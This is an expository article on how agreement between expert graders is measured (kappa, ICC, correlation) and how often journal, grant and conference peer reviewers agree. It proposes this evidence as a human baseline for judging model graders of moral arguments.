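# Agreement among academic peer reviewers as a baseline for grading moral arguments

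## What does it mean for two expert graders to agree?

Grading a moral argument means judging how well someone has supported a conclusion about right and wrong, whatever the grader thinks of the conclusion itself. Philosophers do this when they mark ethics essays. Researchers who test AI systems now want large numbers of such grades to learn whether a system reasons well about moral questions, not just whether it gives a popular answer. For *MoReBench* (2025), a test with 1,000 moral dilemmas, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria for what good reasoning should include or, in some cases, avoid. A language model then checked AI systems' reasoning against these criteria. Written criteria like these make up a rubric, and a language model that scores in place of a person is called a model judge.

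We don't know whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory, so we can't mark a system right or wrong for endorsing it. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) therefore rates arguments instead of conclusions. One of its examples is a mock proof that an "ought" can follow from an "is": Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". But that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and three expert raters gave the objection 0, 0 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another critique says the hidden "ought" is in the second premise, which implies that people should do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they should. The same raters gave that one 0.95, 1 and 1. They could score both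 critiques without first settling the is–ought question.

Three people gave nearly the same scores, which is reassuring. Agreement is also the first thing anyone can check when there is no answer key, by having a second competent grader score the same texts alone and seeing whether the scores match.

Academics have long measured how far expert graders agree in peer review, where a journal editor or funder sends a manuscript or grant proposal to a few experts, called reviewers or referees, and each judges its quality. Like graders of moral arguments, reviewers judge reasoning without an answer key. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) found 84 studies, published between 1966 and 2008, of how far independent reviews of the same document agree. The 48 studies that could be pooled covered 19,443 manuscripts, and agreement was low on average.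 Agreement about moral arguments has been studied far less, so peer review is the natural place to look for a human baseline, meaning a level of agreement among experts against which to compare a model judge.

Agreement among peer reviewers may not be a suitable baseline for grading moral arguments, because a referee weighs novelty, the journal's standards and whether the topic deserves the space, while someone scoring a 300-word explanation against a rubric has a narrower job. Testing whether the comparison is fair requires putting both kinds of agreement on the same scale, and "agreement" can refer to several quantities that can give conflicting results.

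### Percent agreement and kappa

Percent agreement is the share of texts on which two graders give the same verdict. It is easy to compute but can be misleading, because two graders would sometimes agree by chance even if they hadn't read the texts.

Suppose two graders read the same 100 moral explanations and each pass 80. They both pass 68, both fail 8, and split on the other 24, so they agree on 76%. If their verdicts were unrelated but each still passed 80%, both would pass a text 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both would fail it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. They would then agree on 68% by chance, only eight percentage points below the 76%.

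Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, expresses those eight points as a share of the most that was possible beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With observed agreement of 0.76 and chance agreement of 0.68, kappa is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as chance would produce, and a negative value means less.

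If each grader passed only half the explanations and the number of disputes stayed at 24, chance agreement would fall to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.52.

| | 80 of 100 pass | 50 of 100 pass |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders pass | 68 | 38 |
| Both graders fail | 8 | 38 |
| Graders split | 24 | 24 |
| Percent agreement | 76% | 76% |
| Chance agreement | 68% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.25 | 0.52 |

The lower kappa partly reflects how the graders differ and is partly a quirk of the formula. In the left-hand batch, assuming neither grader knows the other's verdicts, a writer whom one grader fails has a 60% chance of passing with the other (12 of 20). In the right-hand batch, the chance is 24% (12 of 50). If the point of grading is to catch bad arguments, the left-hand pair is doing it poorly, which can't be seen from the 76% agreement rate alone.

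Kappa can also collapse when graders give nearly every text the same verdict. If two graders both pass the same 49 of 50 texts and split on the last one, they agree on 98%, but kappa is exactly zero. Statisticians call this the paradox of high agreement and low kappa. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out of its main results because its sets of human labels are lopsided by design. On one set, the human labellers initially agreed on 49 of 50 items. The paper reports percent agreement instead, along with variants of kappa that handle lopsided labels better. One variant, PABAK, avoids the paradox by in effect fixing chance agreement at 50% for a two-way verdict. But it would give 0.52 for both batches in the table, which removes the warning about the failing essays.

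A kappa is hard to interpret without the percent agreement and the pass rates, and two kappas from batches with different pass rates are not directly comparable. Verbal labels don't help much either. Many papers call a kappa "slight" up to 0.20 and "substantial" from 0.61, cut-offs that the statisticians who proposed them in 1977 called arbitrary.

Raw agreement and kappa may also describe different sets of items. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compares 21 model judges with human verdicts on pairs of chatbot answers, and reports about 85% raw agreement and a kappa of about 0.48 on one popular benchmark. On a two-way choice with evenly split labels, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. The raw figure here leaves out every pair that the human called a tie, so kappa's correction for chance cannot be the only reason the two numbers differ.

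### Scores on a scale

Graders of arguments usually give marks on a scale, but plain kappa ignores the size of a disagreement, so it treats a 4 against a 5 the same as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements more weight. Researchers often square the gap, so that a difference of one point counts 1 and a difference of four points counts 16. They then compare the total with what chance would produce.

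Pearson's correlation, written r, measures how closely one grader's scores follow a straight-line function of the other's, on a scale from −1 to 1. Spearman's correlation uses only the rank order of the scores, so it measures how similarly the two graders ordered the texts.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the measure that matters most for peer review scores. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, build it up from a simple model of a score. Each score is the sum of four parts: the overall average, how far this text truly sits above or below that average, how harsh or lenient this grader is, and noise. The ICC is then the share of the variation that comes from the texts:

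ICC (absolute agreement) = text variance / (text variance + severity variance + noise variance)

ICC (consistency) = text variance / (text variance + noise variance)

The consistency version leaves out severity, the tendency of one grader to mark everything higher or lower than another. In both versions, the ICC is 0.5 if the unwanted variance is as large as the variance between texts. Researchers often call values above 0.8 or 0.9 good or excellent, though Liljequist and colleagues add that how high a value needs to be depends on what the scores are for. Both formulas measure the reliability of a single grader's score, and an average over several graders is more reliable.

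Like kappa, the ICC will be low when the essays are all about equally good, even if the graders are careful, because its numerator is the variance between texts.

### Same ranking, different severity

Suppose one grader scores five texts 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 out of 10, and a harsher grader scores the same texts 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Their Pearson correlation, Spearman correlation and consistency ICC are all 1. But they never give a text the same score, and their absolute-agreement ICC is 0.56. If the pass mark is 5, the lenient grader passes four texts and the harsh one passes two.

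Liljequist and colleagues recommend computing both versions of the ICC. When the two values are nearly equal, the graders are about equally severe, and when the consistency value is clearly higher, they differ in severity.

Correlation is unaffected by differences in spread as well as differences in severity. If a timid grader marks the five texts 5, 5.5, 6, 6.5 and 7, the average is the same as the lenient grader's and the correlation is still 1, but the scores cover only half the range and the consistency ICC falls to 0.80. Bornmann and colleagues warn about this in their own data. The ordinary correlation matches the classical ICC only when the reviewers' scores have the same average and spread. Otherwise it overstates agreement, sometimes by a lot, so a correlation from one study of reviewers can't be treated as equivalent to an ICC from another.

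Graders can agree on which work is better and still disagree on whether it is good enough to pass. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) had six AI models grade the same answers, which 12 AI systems had written to German law exam cases. The judges ranked the systems in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.97 between the main judge and the other five. But they differed a great deal on whether an answer deserved to pass. With the pass mark at 50 points out of 100, the strictest judge passed 58% of the answers and the most lenient passed 88%.

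Differences in severity are easier to correct than differences in ranking. If a grader is known to score ten points high, someone can subtract ten points, but this kind of adjustment won't reconcile two graders who put the texts in a different order. When Nagl and colleagues adjusted each judge's scores by its average difference from human graders, the pass rates moved closer together, to between 46% and 62%. The correction was imperfect, partly because a judge's leniency can vary with the type of answer. One judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored about 7 points above the human graders on answers written by people (some with AI help) and about 18 points above them on answers written by AI systems.

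The kind of agreement that matters depends on how the grades will be used. Agreement on ranking is enough for picking the better of two arguments. Deciding whether an argument is good enough to publish or act on also requires agreement on how good it is. Cooper and colleagues measure both. Their ranking measure penalises a model for each pair of critiques of the same position that it puts in the wrong order, and the penalty is bigger when the human rater saw a bigger difference. Their other measure compares the scores themselves, because someone looking for a very strong critique needs a model's 0.9 to mean roughly what an expert's 0.9 means.

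Absolute measures have a weakness too, because an uncertain model can reduce its average squared error by giving scores closer to the middle of the scale. In the 2025 tests by Cooper and colleagues, only a few leading models had a smaller squared error on the overall score than a dummy grader that couldn't tell good critiques from bad ones and gave every critique the dataset's average, a little over 0.3.

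How much two graders agree also depends on which score one compares. For one critique of approval voting in the same dataset, a rater put the centrality of the point under attack at 0.34 and the strength of the attack at 0.94. Another rater put them at 0.50 and 0.55, yet their overall scores were much closer, at 0.35 and 0.27. It is often ambiguous whether a critique is a strong attack on a side issue or a weak attack on the main one, so Cooper and colleagues advise against using either score alone and multiply the two together.

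### Agreeing and being wrong

Everything so far concerns reliability, which is whether a second grader, or the same grader on another day, would give the same score. Validity is whether the score measures what it is supposed to, here the quality of the argument. Validity requires some reliability, since two graders whose scores are unrelated can't both be tracking quality, but reliability is far from enough. Two philosophers with the same training might both reward confident prose, or both miss the same hole in an argument, and their agreement would look excellent. Adding more graders of the same kind doesn't remove a shared error like this.

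A model judge can be consistent and still biased, which is easy to test because a model can grade the same answers repeatedly. Norman and colleagues showed model judges the same pairs of answers several times and in both orders, so a judge with no preference for position should choose the first answer half the time. Two of the models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a repeat reliability above 0.95 but missed that even split by about 19 and 12 percentage points respectively, so their stable verdicts depended partly on the order of the answers.

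Graders of moral arguments can also go wrong by faithfully applying a faulty rubric. In *MoReBench*, two experts independently decided whether AI responses met each criterion, and their kappa was 0.75. This is high, but it measures only their agreement on whether responses met the criteria as written. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) examined the criteria and concluded that 44% of the human-written rubrics broke the benchmark's own requirement of generality. When they rewrote those rubrics to comply and had the same model judge rescore the same responses, the scores rose by 18.4 points on average.

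The rise doesn't prove that the new rubrics are better. A more general criterion is easier to satisfy, so scores were likely to go up, and whether the broader wording captures good moral reasoning is another judgment without an answer key. But the old and new scores can't both be right about how well these systems reason, and a kappa of 0.75 between the experts doesn't help us decide which to believe.

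## How often do academic reviewers agree?

Two reviewers of the same manuscript agree only slightly more often than they would by chance. Bornmann and colleagues took 70 agreement coefficients from the 48 studies they could pool. The 44 intraclass correlations and other correlations averaged 0.34, and the 26 kappas averaged 0.17.

An ICC of 0.34 means that only about a third of the variation in scores comes from differences between the manuscripts. If scores follow a bell curve and one reviewer puts a manuscript in the better half of the pile, the other reviewer will do the same about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

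Even 0.34 is probably too high. It comes from a random-effects model, which allows the true level of agreement to differ between studies and gives small studies considerable weight. A fixed-effects model, which assumes one true level everywhere and weights studies by their precision, gives 0.23. That assumption is false, since the studies differed far more than sampling error can explain, but the gap between the two figures is still informative because it reflects lower agreement in the larger studies. Bornmann and colleagues estimate that increasing a study's sample from 100 manuscripts to 500 lowers the reported reliability from 0.40 to 0.34. They suspect publication bias, in which small studies with disappointing results go unpublished while large ones are published anyway. Agreement was also higher in studies that didn't describe the reviewers' rating scale, an omission they take as a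 sign of poor quality.

Agreement did not differ detectably among the four groups of academic fields they compared: economics and law, the natural sciences, medicine, and the social sciences. They had no category for the humanities. Whether reviewers read full papers or short abstracts made no detectable difference either.

Bornmann and colleagues wrongly interpret the kappa of 0.17 as meaning that reviewers agreed on "17% more of the manuscripts" than chance would predict. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If chance alone would produce agreement on half the manuscripts, a kappa of 0.17 means reviewers agreed on 58.5% of them, a gain of 8.5 percentage points. If chance would produce agreement on 68%, the gain is only 5.4 points.

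The other problem is how they combined ICCs with ordinary correlations. They took the square root of each ICC, averaged all the coefficients, and squared the result. Squaring undoes the root for the ICCs, but nine of the 44 coefficients were ordinary correlations between reviewers, which they included without taking a root. A correlation between two reviewers' scores already estimates single-rater reliability, so squaring it wrongly shrinks it, for example from 0.5 to 0.25.

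Squaring the correlations had little effect on the paper's headline figure. The regression results imply that the nine correlations averaged about 0.60, or 0.36 after squaring, while the 35 ICCs averaged 0.34. So 0.34 is a fair summary of the ICC studies. But the paper's finding that the choice of coefficient made no difference does not hold, because the proper comparison was 0.60 against 0.34.

### From one journal to the next

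Agreement at individual journals varies widely around the average. *Can journal reviewers dependably assess rigour, significance, and originality in theoretical papers?* (Thelwall and Hołyst, 2023) lists results from about two dozen samples. For overall recommendations, *Law and Society Review* had an ICC of 0.17 on 251 manuscripts, while one sample of 71 manuscripts from *American Psychologist* had an ICC of 0.59. Those two results fit the pattern of small studies finding more agreement, but the medical journal *Stroke* had an ICC of 0.55 on a sample that may have included almost 13,000 manuscripts.

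Rothwell and Martyn (2000) compared reviewers' three-way recommendations at two unnamed clinical neuroscience journals. Kappa was 0.28 on 116 manuscripts at one journal and 0.08, barely better than chance, on 179 at the other.

The highest ICC in the list, 0.71, comes from an exercise closer to marking against a rubric than to refereeing. Nine judges of mixed experience scored 36 health sciences review articles on specific points of method, such as whether the authors had avoided bias in selecting studies, and then gave each article an overall score.

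### Is it easier to agree on bad work?

Reviewers for one medical journal agreed more about rejection than about any other recommendation. Cicchetti (1993), in *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions*, a reprint of a 1991 article, describes 866 submissions to the journal, whose reviewers chose among six recommendations. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.44 on rejection, between 0.27 and 0.33 on the three grades of acceptance, and about 0.1 on advice to resubmit or to try a specialty journal.

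Cicchetti's figures from the *Journal of Abnormal Psychology* are much weaker evidence. Across 1,319 manuscripts, reviewers agreed on 70% of those that drew a negative recommendation but only 44% of those that drew a positive one. This gap is almost entirely due to reviewers recommending rejection more often than acceptance, although Cicchetti argues that it is independent of that. Since 65% of recommendations were negative, two reviewers choosing at random in that proportion would agree on 65% of the negative verdicts and 35% of the positive ones. The real reviewers beat that by 5 points out of a possible 35 on rejection and by 9 out of a possible 65 on acceptance. Kappa is about 0.14 for both, and it is always the same for both when there are only two verdicts.

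Grant reviewers also agree more often on weak applications than on strong ones, before correcting for chance. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* applied a hypothetical funding cut-off to reviewers' scores and found that pairs of reviewers agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Here too, if most applications fall below the cut-off, chance alone would produce some of this gap. So a claim that experts can at least agree on which moral arguments are bad should include the percentage of arguments they failed.

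### Scoring rigour separately

A reviewer's overall recommendation combines judgments about whether a paper is sound, new and important. Grading a moral argument mostly requires judging soundness. If reviewers agreed about soundness and disagreed only about importance, the low average agreement among journal reviewers would be a poor guide to how well experts could grade arguments.

Thelwall and Hołyst tested this in a setting that should favour agreement. They used 505 theoretical articles submitted to the journal *SciPost Physics*, where a suitable reviewer might follow every step of the mathematics. Reviewers scored validity, significance and originality on six-point scales. Agreement between the first two reviewers was similarly poor on all three, with ICCs of 0.40 for validity (which Thelwall and Hołyst treat as rigour), 0.39 for significance and 0.36 for originality. Those differences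 are well within the margin of error.

However, 86% of the paired scores were within one point of each other. Just under half of reviewers chose the second-highest score on each quality, and bunching like this lowers an ICC.

Reviewers may also have failed to distinguish the three qualities. The same reviewer's scores for significance and originality correlated at 0.63, which is higher than the correlation between two reviewers' scores for either quality. Important physics may tend to be original, or a reviewer's general impression of the article may have influenced both scores. The journal's scale ran "poor, low, ok, good, high, top", with no definitions, so these results don't show how well physicists would agree if they had a proper rubric.

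Referees also disagree when they don't have to decide whether a journal should publish an article. In Italy's national research assessment, two experts scored articles that were already published, giving up to 10 points each for originality, significance and rigour, for a total between 3 and 30. On 1,008 physics articles, the ICC for their totals was 0.40, compared with 0.45 for the summed scores at *SciPost Physics*. The two Italian totals were identical for 9% of articles and within three points of each other for 51%.

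### Grant proposals

Reviewers of grant proposals agree about as little as journal reviewers, or slightly less. Jerrim and de Vries (2020), in *Are peer-reviews of grant proposals reliable?*, analysed 15,047 reviews of 4,144 proposals to the UK's Economic and Social Research Council. Two reviewers' overall grades, on a six-point scale, correlated at about 0.2. Reviewers nominated by applicants almost always gave high grades, and their grades were almost unrelated to those of independent reviewers. A single bad review cut a proposal's chance of funding from around 55% to around 25%, even when the other reviewers had rated it highly.

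Other funders' figures are close to this. *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) reports an ICC of 0.26 for 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* (Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding, 2017) cites about 0.23 for medical research. It also cites two studies that found higher agreement, one of which reported 0.80 using a model that included some of the complexities of the review process.

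The largest dataset comes from Norway. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected almost 135,000 reviews from four funders. After exclusions, 24,690 applications remained. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder.

Funders don't rely on a single review, though. If r is the reliability of one reviewer and k is the number of independent reviewers, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of their average:

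panel reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

At the Norwegian Cancer Society, r was 0.29 and each application had 4.7 reviews on average, which gives a panel reliability of about 0.65. Panel reliability at the other three funders was between 0.50 and 0.61. To reach 0.75, a common threshold for "good" reliability, the four funders would need between 8 and 14 reviewers per application.

Reviewers for the Foundation Dam, a health funder, differed least among the four funders' reviewers. On a seven-point scale, their scores were on average 0.54 points from the mean for the application. Yet Dam had the lowest ICC (0.18) because its applications all got similar scores. The Kavli Trust had an average deviation almost twice as large (1.00) but a higher ICC (0.26).

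Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that correcting for each reviewer's general harshness or leniency would reduce the average disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement depended on which reviewer judged which application. If the same holds for graders of moral arguments, adjusting for harsh graders will do little to reduce their disagreement.

The most discouraging results concern grant review at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the agency's review process with 25 applications and found no agreement on their quality. The outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposal. However, all the applications had eventually won funding. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee argue in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating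 the internal validity* that such a narrow range of quality can by itself reduce measured agreement to zero.

A second NIH study covered a somewhat wider range of proposals. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, had 412 scientists review 48 proposals, half of them in versions that the NIH had turned down. Each proposal got about 26 reviews, far more than proposals normally get. They estimated that the average of three reviewers has a reliability of 0.2 and that it would take 12 reviewers to reach 0.5. By the Spearman–Brown formula, these figures imply a reliability of about 0.08 for a single reviewer. All 48 proposals eventually won funding, so the sample still lacks hopeless ones.

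Reviewers agreed most about the quality of the investigator, where three of them reached 0.29. Forscher and colleagues speculate that this is because people can count someone's past grants and publications. Counting these produces agreement whether or not it identifies good science. Reviewers agreed much less about the proposal's significance, where 21 of them would be needed to reach 0.5.

### Two committees, the same papers

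Making the final decision twice shows directly how much it depended on luck, which an ICC doesn't measure. Jerrim and de Vries describe an early attempt in which Cole and colleagues (1981) sent 150 US National Science Foundation applications to new reviewers. About a quarter would have had a different outcome.

NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, has run the same experiment twice on live submissions. In 2014 its organisers sent about 10% of submissions to two separate committees, each with its own reviewers and area chairs (the senior academics who manage a paper's review). *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) gives the full results. In 2021 the organisers repeated the experiment with over five times as many papers, and didn't tell those reviewing the duplicated papers about it. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*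 (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes this second experiment.

| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
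| Kappa (calculated from the counts) | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The committees disagreed on only about a quarter of papers, largely because they both rejected most of them. They agreed much less on which papers to accept. In 2021 the two committees made 401 acceptances between them (206 and 195), and 203 of these, or 51%, were of papers that the other committee rejected. If the committees had chosen papers at random, the share would have been about 77%. The process was clearly better than a lottery, but an accepted paper had only about an even chance of being accepted by the other committee.

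Rejections were more stable. Of the papers that one committee rejected in 2021, the other would have accepted only 15%, compared with 17.5% in 2014. As with the psychology manuscripts, this stability mostly reflects the low acceptance rate.

Some of the conflicts were close calls. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted certain borderline decisions as agreement, the share of inconsistent decisions fell from 23% to 16%. But on 24 papers, each committee's panel of three or four experts was unanimous and the two panels reached opposite decisions, so a panel can evidently be unanimous by luck.

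Agreement was lowest for the top papers. The committees picked 29 and 25 papers for talks or special mention, with only three in common. Agreement on ethics was no better. One committee flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Because almost every paper went unflagged, raw agreement was about 96%, but kappa works out to only 0.11. Flagging a possible ethical problem in a machine learning paper is different from grading a moral argument, and the reviewers disagreed partly because they were unsure what to flag.

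The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.55 in 2014 and 0.575 in 2021. Each average covers three or more reviewers, so these correlations aren't comparable with the single-reviewer figures for journals and grants. The Spearman–Brown formula converts them to a single-reviewer reliability of roughly 0.25 to 0.3, which is about what the grant studies found.

Cortes and Lawrence's results imply a higher figure, a correlation of 0.50 between two single reviewers. They fitted a model to about 6,000 review scores from 2014 and concluded that, after adjusting for how harsh each reviewer was, half the variation was opinion that other reviewers didn't share. Average scores from groups of three such reviewers should correlate at about 0.75, which doesn't really fit the 0.55 between committees, though Cortes and Lawrence regard the two results as consistent. One possible explanation is that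 reviewers of the same paper had influenced one another's scores.

### After reviewers talk to each other

Newer data from another large machine learning conference, ICLR, show that reviewers can agree more after discussion. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) compares public ratings from before and after authors replied and reviewers conferred. For 2025 papers that remained under consideration, two reviews of the same paper correlated at 0.15 before this stage and 0.33 after it.

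The agreement experts reach through discussion doesn't seem to carry over to a second group of experts, so the second number may overstate the real level of expert agreement, even though discussion gives experts a chance to spot their mistakes. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the correlation between the two committees' averages rose only from 0.575 to 0.586 after discussion. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports a starker result using Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa on which 0 is again chance. Alpha was 0.08 for individual reviewers before discussion. Afterward, it was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between panels.

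Arbuzov and colleagues also simulated what happens if reviewers shift their scores as they did at ICLR but learn nothing new about the papers. For 2025, agreement rose from 0.15 to 0.26, but only 58% of the papers chosen ranked among the best 32% in quality, down from 61%. Quality here means whatever a paper's reviewers' scores have in common. The actual effect may have been better than this, because real replies from authors can correct reviewers' errors. Even so, a human baseline for independent graders should use the scores reviewers gave before they conferred.

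Agreement in ICLR's first round has also been falling. Among all rated papers, including those that authors later withdrew, the correlation between two reviews was 0.25 in 2023 and 0.19 in 2025. For the 2027 conference, whose reviews were public by November 2026, it was 0.16, but ICLR had by then cut the rating scale from six levels to four, and this figure excludes papers already withdrawn. The correlation fell up to 2025 because fewer papers got clearly high ratings, which made the papers harder to tell apart. Ratings of the same paper were no further apart than before, so careless reviewing doesn't explain that drop.

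ICLR didn't run a two-committee experiment in these years. In a simulation based on the 2027 ratings, fresh reviewers would reject 53% of the accepted papers, compared with 44% in 2023. Both figures assume that the conference accepts the top 32% of papers by average rating.

### The measurements side by side

In this table, agreement should be higher in the rows for committees and for averages of several reviewers than in the rows for single reviewers, even if the individual experts are no more consistent.

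| Setting | What experts judged | Coefficient | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journals | Manuscripts and abstracts, 44 coefficients | Pooled ICC | 0.34 (0.23 with fixed effects) | Bornmann and colleagues |
| Journals | Manuscripts and abstracts, 26 coefficients | Pooled kappa | 0.17 | Bornmann and colleagues |
| Journals | 866 medical submissions | Weighted kappa | 0.30 | Cicchetti |
| Journals | 179 and 116 neuroscience manuscripts | Unweighted kappa | 0.08 and 0.28 | Rothwell and Martyn, in Thelwall and Hołyst |
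| Journals | 505 theoretical physics articles | ICC | 0.40 rigour, 0.39 significance, 0.36 originality | Thelwall and Hołyst |
| Published articles | 1,008 physics articles, Italian assessment | ICC of total scores | 0.40 | Thelwall and Hołyst |
| Grants | 4,144 UK social science proposals | Correlation | About 0.2 | Jerrim and de Vries |
| Grants | 8,329 Austrian proposals | ICC | 0.26 | Mutz and colleagues |
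| Grants | 24,690 Norwegian applications | ICC, single review | 0.18 to 0.29 | Hesselberg and colleagues |
| Grants | 25 NIH applications, all eventually funded | ICC | 0 | Pier and colleagues |
| Grants | 48 NIH proposals, all eventually funded | Reliability of a three-reviewer average | 0.2 | Forscher and colleagues |
| Conferences | 166 NeurIPS papers, 2014 | Kappa between committee decisions | 0.33 | Calculated from Cortes and Lawrence |
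| Conferences | 882 NeurIPS papers, 2021 | Kappa between committee decisions | 0.34 | Calculated from Beygelzimer and colleagues |
| Conferences | ICLR 2025 papers not withdrawn | Correlation between two reviews | 0.15 before discussion, 0.33 after | Arbuzov and colleagues |
| Conferences | 40,458 ICLR 2027 papers | Correlation between two reviews | 0.16 in the first round | Arbuzov and colleagues |

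## Do reviewers in philosophy and the humanities agree any less?

There is very little evidence either way. Bornmann and colleagues' meta-analysis had no humanities category, and Lee and Schunn (2011), in *Social Biases and Solutions for Procedural Objectivity*, found philosophy "notably excluded" from the large literature on peer review. The exceptions they cited were a study in which sociologists compared rejection rates at five philosophy journals with those in other disciplines, and a later interview study of fellowship panels, in which two of the 84 panellists were philosophers. Neither rejection rates nor interviews measure how often two referees of the same paper agree.

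There is some reason to expect less agreement in the humanities. *Does the perceived quality of interdisciplinary research vary between fields?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2023) draws on Richard Whitley's theory of how disciplines organise themselves. High-energy physicists depend on expensive shared equipment, so they have formed a broad consensus on what good work looks like. In fields where researchers tackle very varied problems and depend little on each other, standards are looser, and two evaluators may look for different things in the same study. Philosophy seems closer to these fields than to physics, since disagreeing with each other is a normal part of philosophers' work.

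### Australian grant proposals

The most direct comparison comes from the Australian Research Council, which funds both the humanities and the sciences. *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review* (Lee 2012) cites a 2003 study by Jayasinghe, Marsh and Bond, which found a single-rater reliability of 0.21 for proposals in the social sciences and humanities and 0.19 for those in the physical sciences. The difference is tiny and in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts.

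Proposals in both groups had about four reviewers each, and Lee gives a reliability of about 0.47 for that number. She describes this as an increase in single-rater reliability, but it must be the reliability of the reviewers' average rating. Some reviewers were more generous than others. For example, North Americans gave higher ratings than Australians, and reviewers nominated by the applicants gave higher ratings than those chosen by the panel. These differences explained little of the variation in ratings.

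The figure of 0.21 combines the humanities with the social sciences. If half the proposals came from each, reliability could be roughly 0.27 in the social sciences and 0.15 in the humanities. That split is plausible because some social scientists agree fairly well by the standards of grant review. Lee also reports that reviewers for the US National Science Foundation reached 0.37 in economics, compared with 0.32 in solid-state physics and 0.25 in chemical dynamics. But the humanities could equally be the more reliable half of the Australian group.

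*Using Peer Review to Evaluate the Societal Relevance of Humanities Research* covers the humanities alone. It modelled many raters' scores for published articles and books from five fields, and found that the choice of reviewers affected the scores more than the content of the research did. But the reviewers were rating relevance to society at large, not quality. A philosopher could think a paper on Kant's table of categories flawless and also irrelevant to society, so disagreement about relevance doesn't imply disagreement about whether an argument works.

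Outside the humanities, too, the reviewer can matter more than the work. Pier and colleagues got a similar result when they recreated the NIH's review of medical research proposals.

### The UK's national assessment

In the Research Excellence Framework (REF), 34 subject panels score research from British universities, and the scores help determine each university's funding. Two assessors from the panel read each article and agree on a joint score, normally from one star to four. When an article has authors at several universities, each university can submit it, so some articles get more than one score. Thelwall and colleagues used provisional scores from the 2021 REF, covering almost 149,000 articles, to see how often the scores for the same article matched.

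The philosophy panel gave matching scores to all 29 articles that more than one university had submitted. The history panel did the same for 40 articles and the English panel for 12. But the physics and business panels' scores also matched on all of their duplicates, 560 and 2,112 articles. The panels probably looked for duplicates and made the scores match, or scored each article only once, and a member of the REF team informally confirmed this to Thelwall. So the matches are weak evidence of how often reviewers agree independently.

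Without such checks, the philosophers' record of 29 matches out of 29 would be very unlikely. If two independent scores had an 86% chance of matching, a record like this would happen about 1.4% of the time. With a 70% chance, it would happen about once in 30,000 tries.

Those two percentages are Thelwall and colleagues' estimates of independent agreement. The 86% comes from archaeology, where scores matched on 38 of 44 articles. Archaeology was the largest of the panels that seem not to have checked their duplicates systematically. The 70% corrects for authors' tendency to submit their best work, which makes articles submitted by several universities more likely to get the same high score. But the correction extrapolates from 40 articles with two submissions and only four with three. Thelwall and colleagues call their inferences about agreement rates "tenuous".

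Even a reliable 70% figure would not be comparable with the journal and grant figures. Each REF score already reflects a discussion between two assessors, and there are only four common scores, with half of all articles getting three stars. Two articles picked at random from the whole exercise have a 38.5% chance of getting the same score.

Scores from different panels are closer to independent, because the panels had no procedure for comparing scores. The right-hand column of this table is calculated from Thelwall and colleagues' counts for each panel.

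| Panel | Scores matched within the panel | Scores matched another panel's |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 100% of 560 articles | 69% of 802 comparisons |
| Chemistry | 99.8% of 306 | 71% of 989 |
| Clinical medicine | 98.8% of 1,249 | 66% of 4,418 |
| Archaeology | 86% of 44 | 62% of 149 |
| Philosophy | 100% of 29 | 78% of 9 |
| History | 100% of 40 | 50% of 40 |
| English | 100% of 12 | 38% of 39 |
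| Art and design | 67% of 24 | 80% of 126 |

History and English look worse than the sciences here. The English panel's scores matched other panels' about as often as the scores of two random articles would. But both percentages come from only around 40 comparisons each, so their margin of error is about plus or minus 15 points. The art and design panel matched other panels more often than any of the sciences did, and more often than it matched itself, which suggests that these numbers depend heavily on which articles happened to be duplicates.

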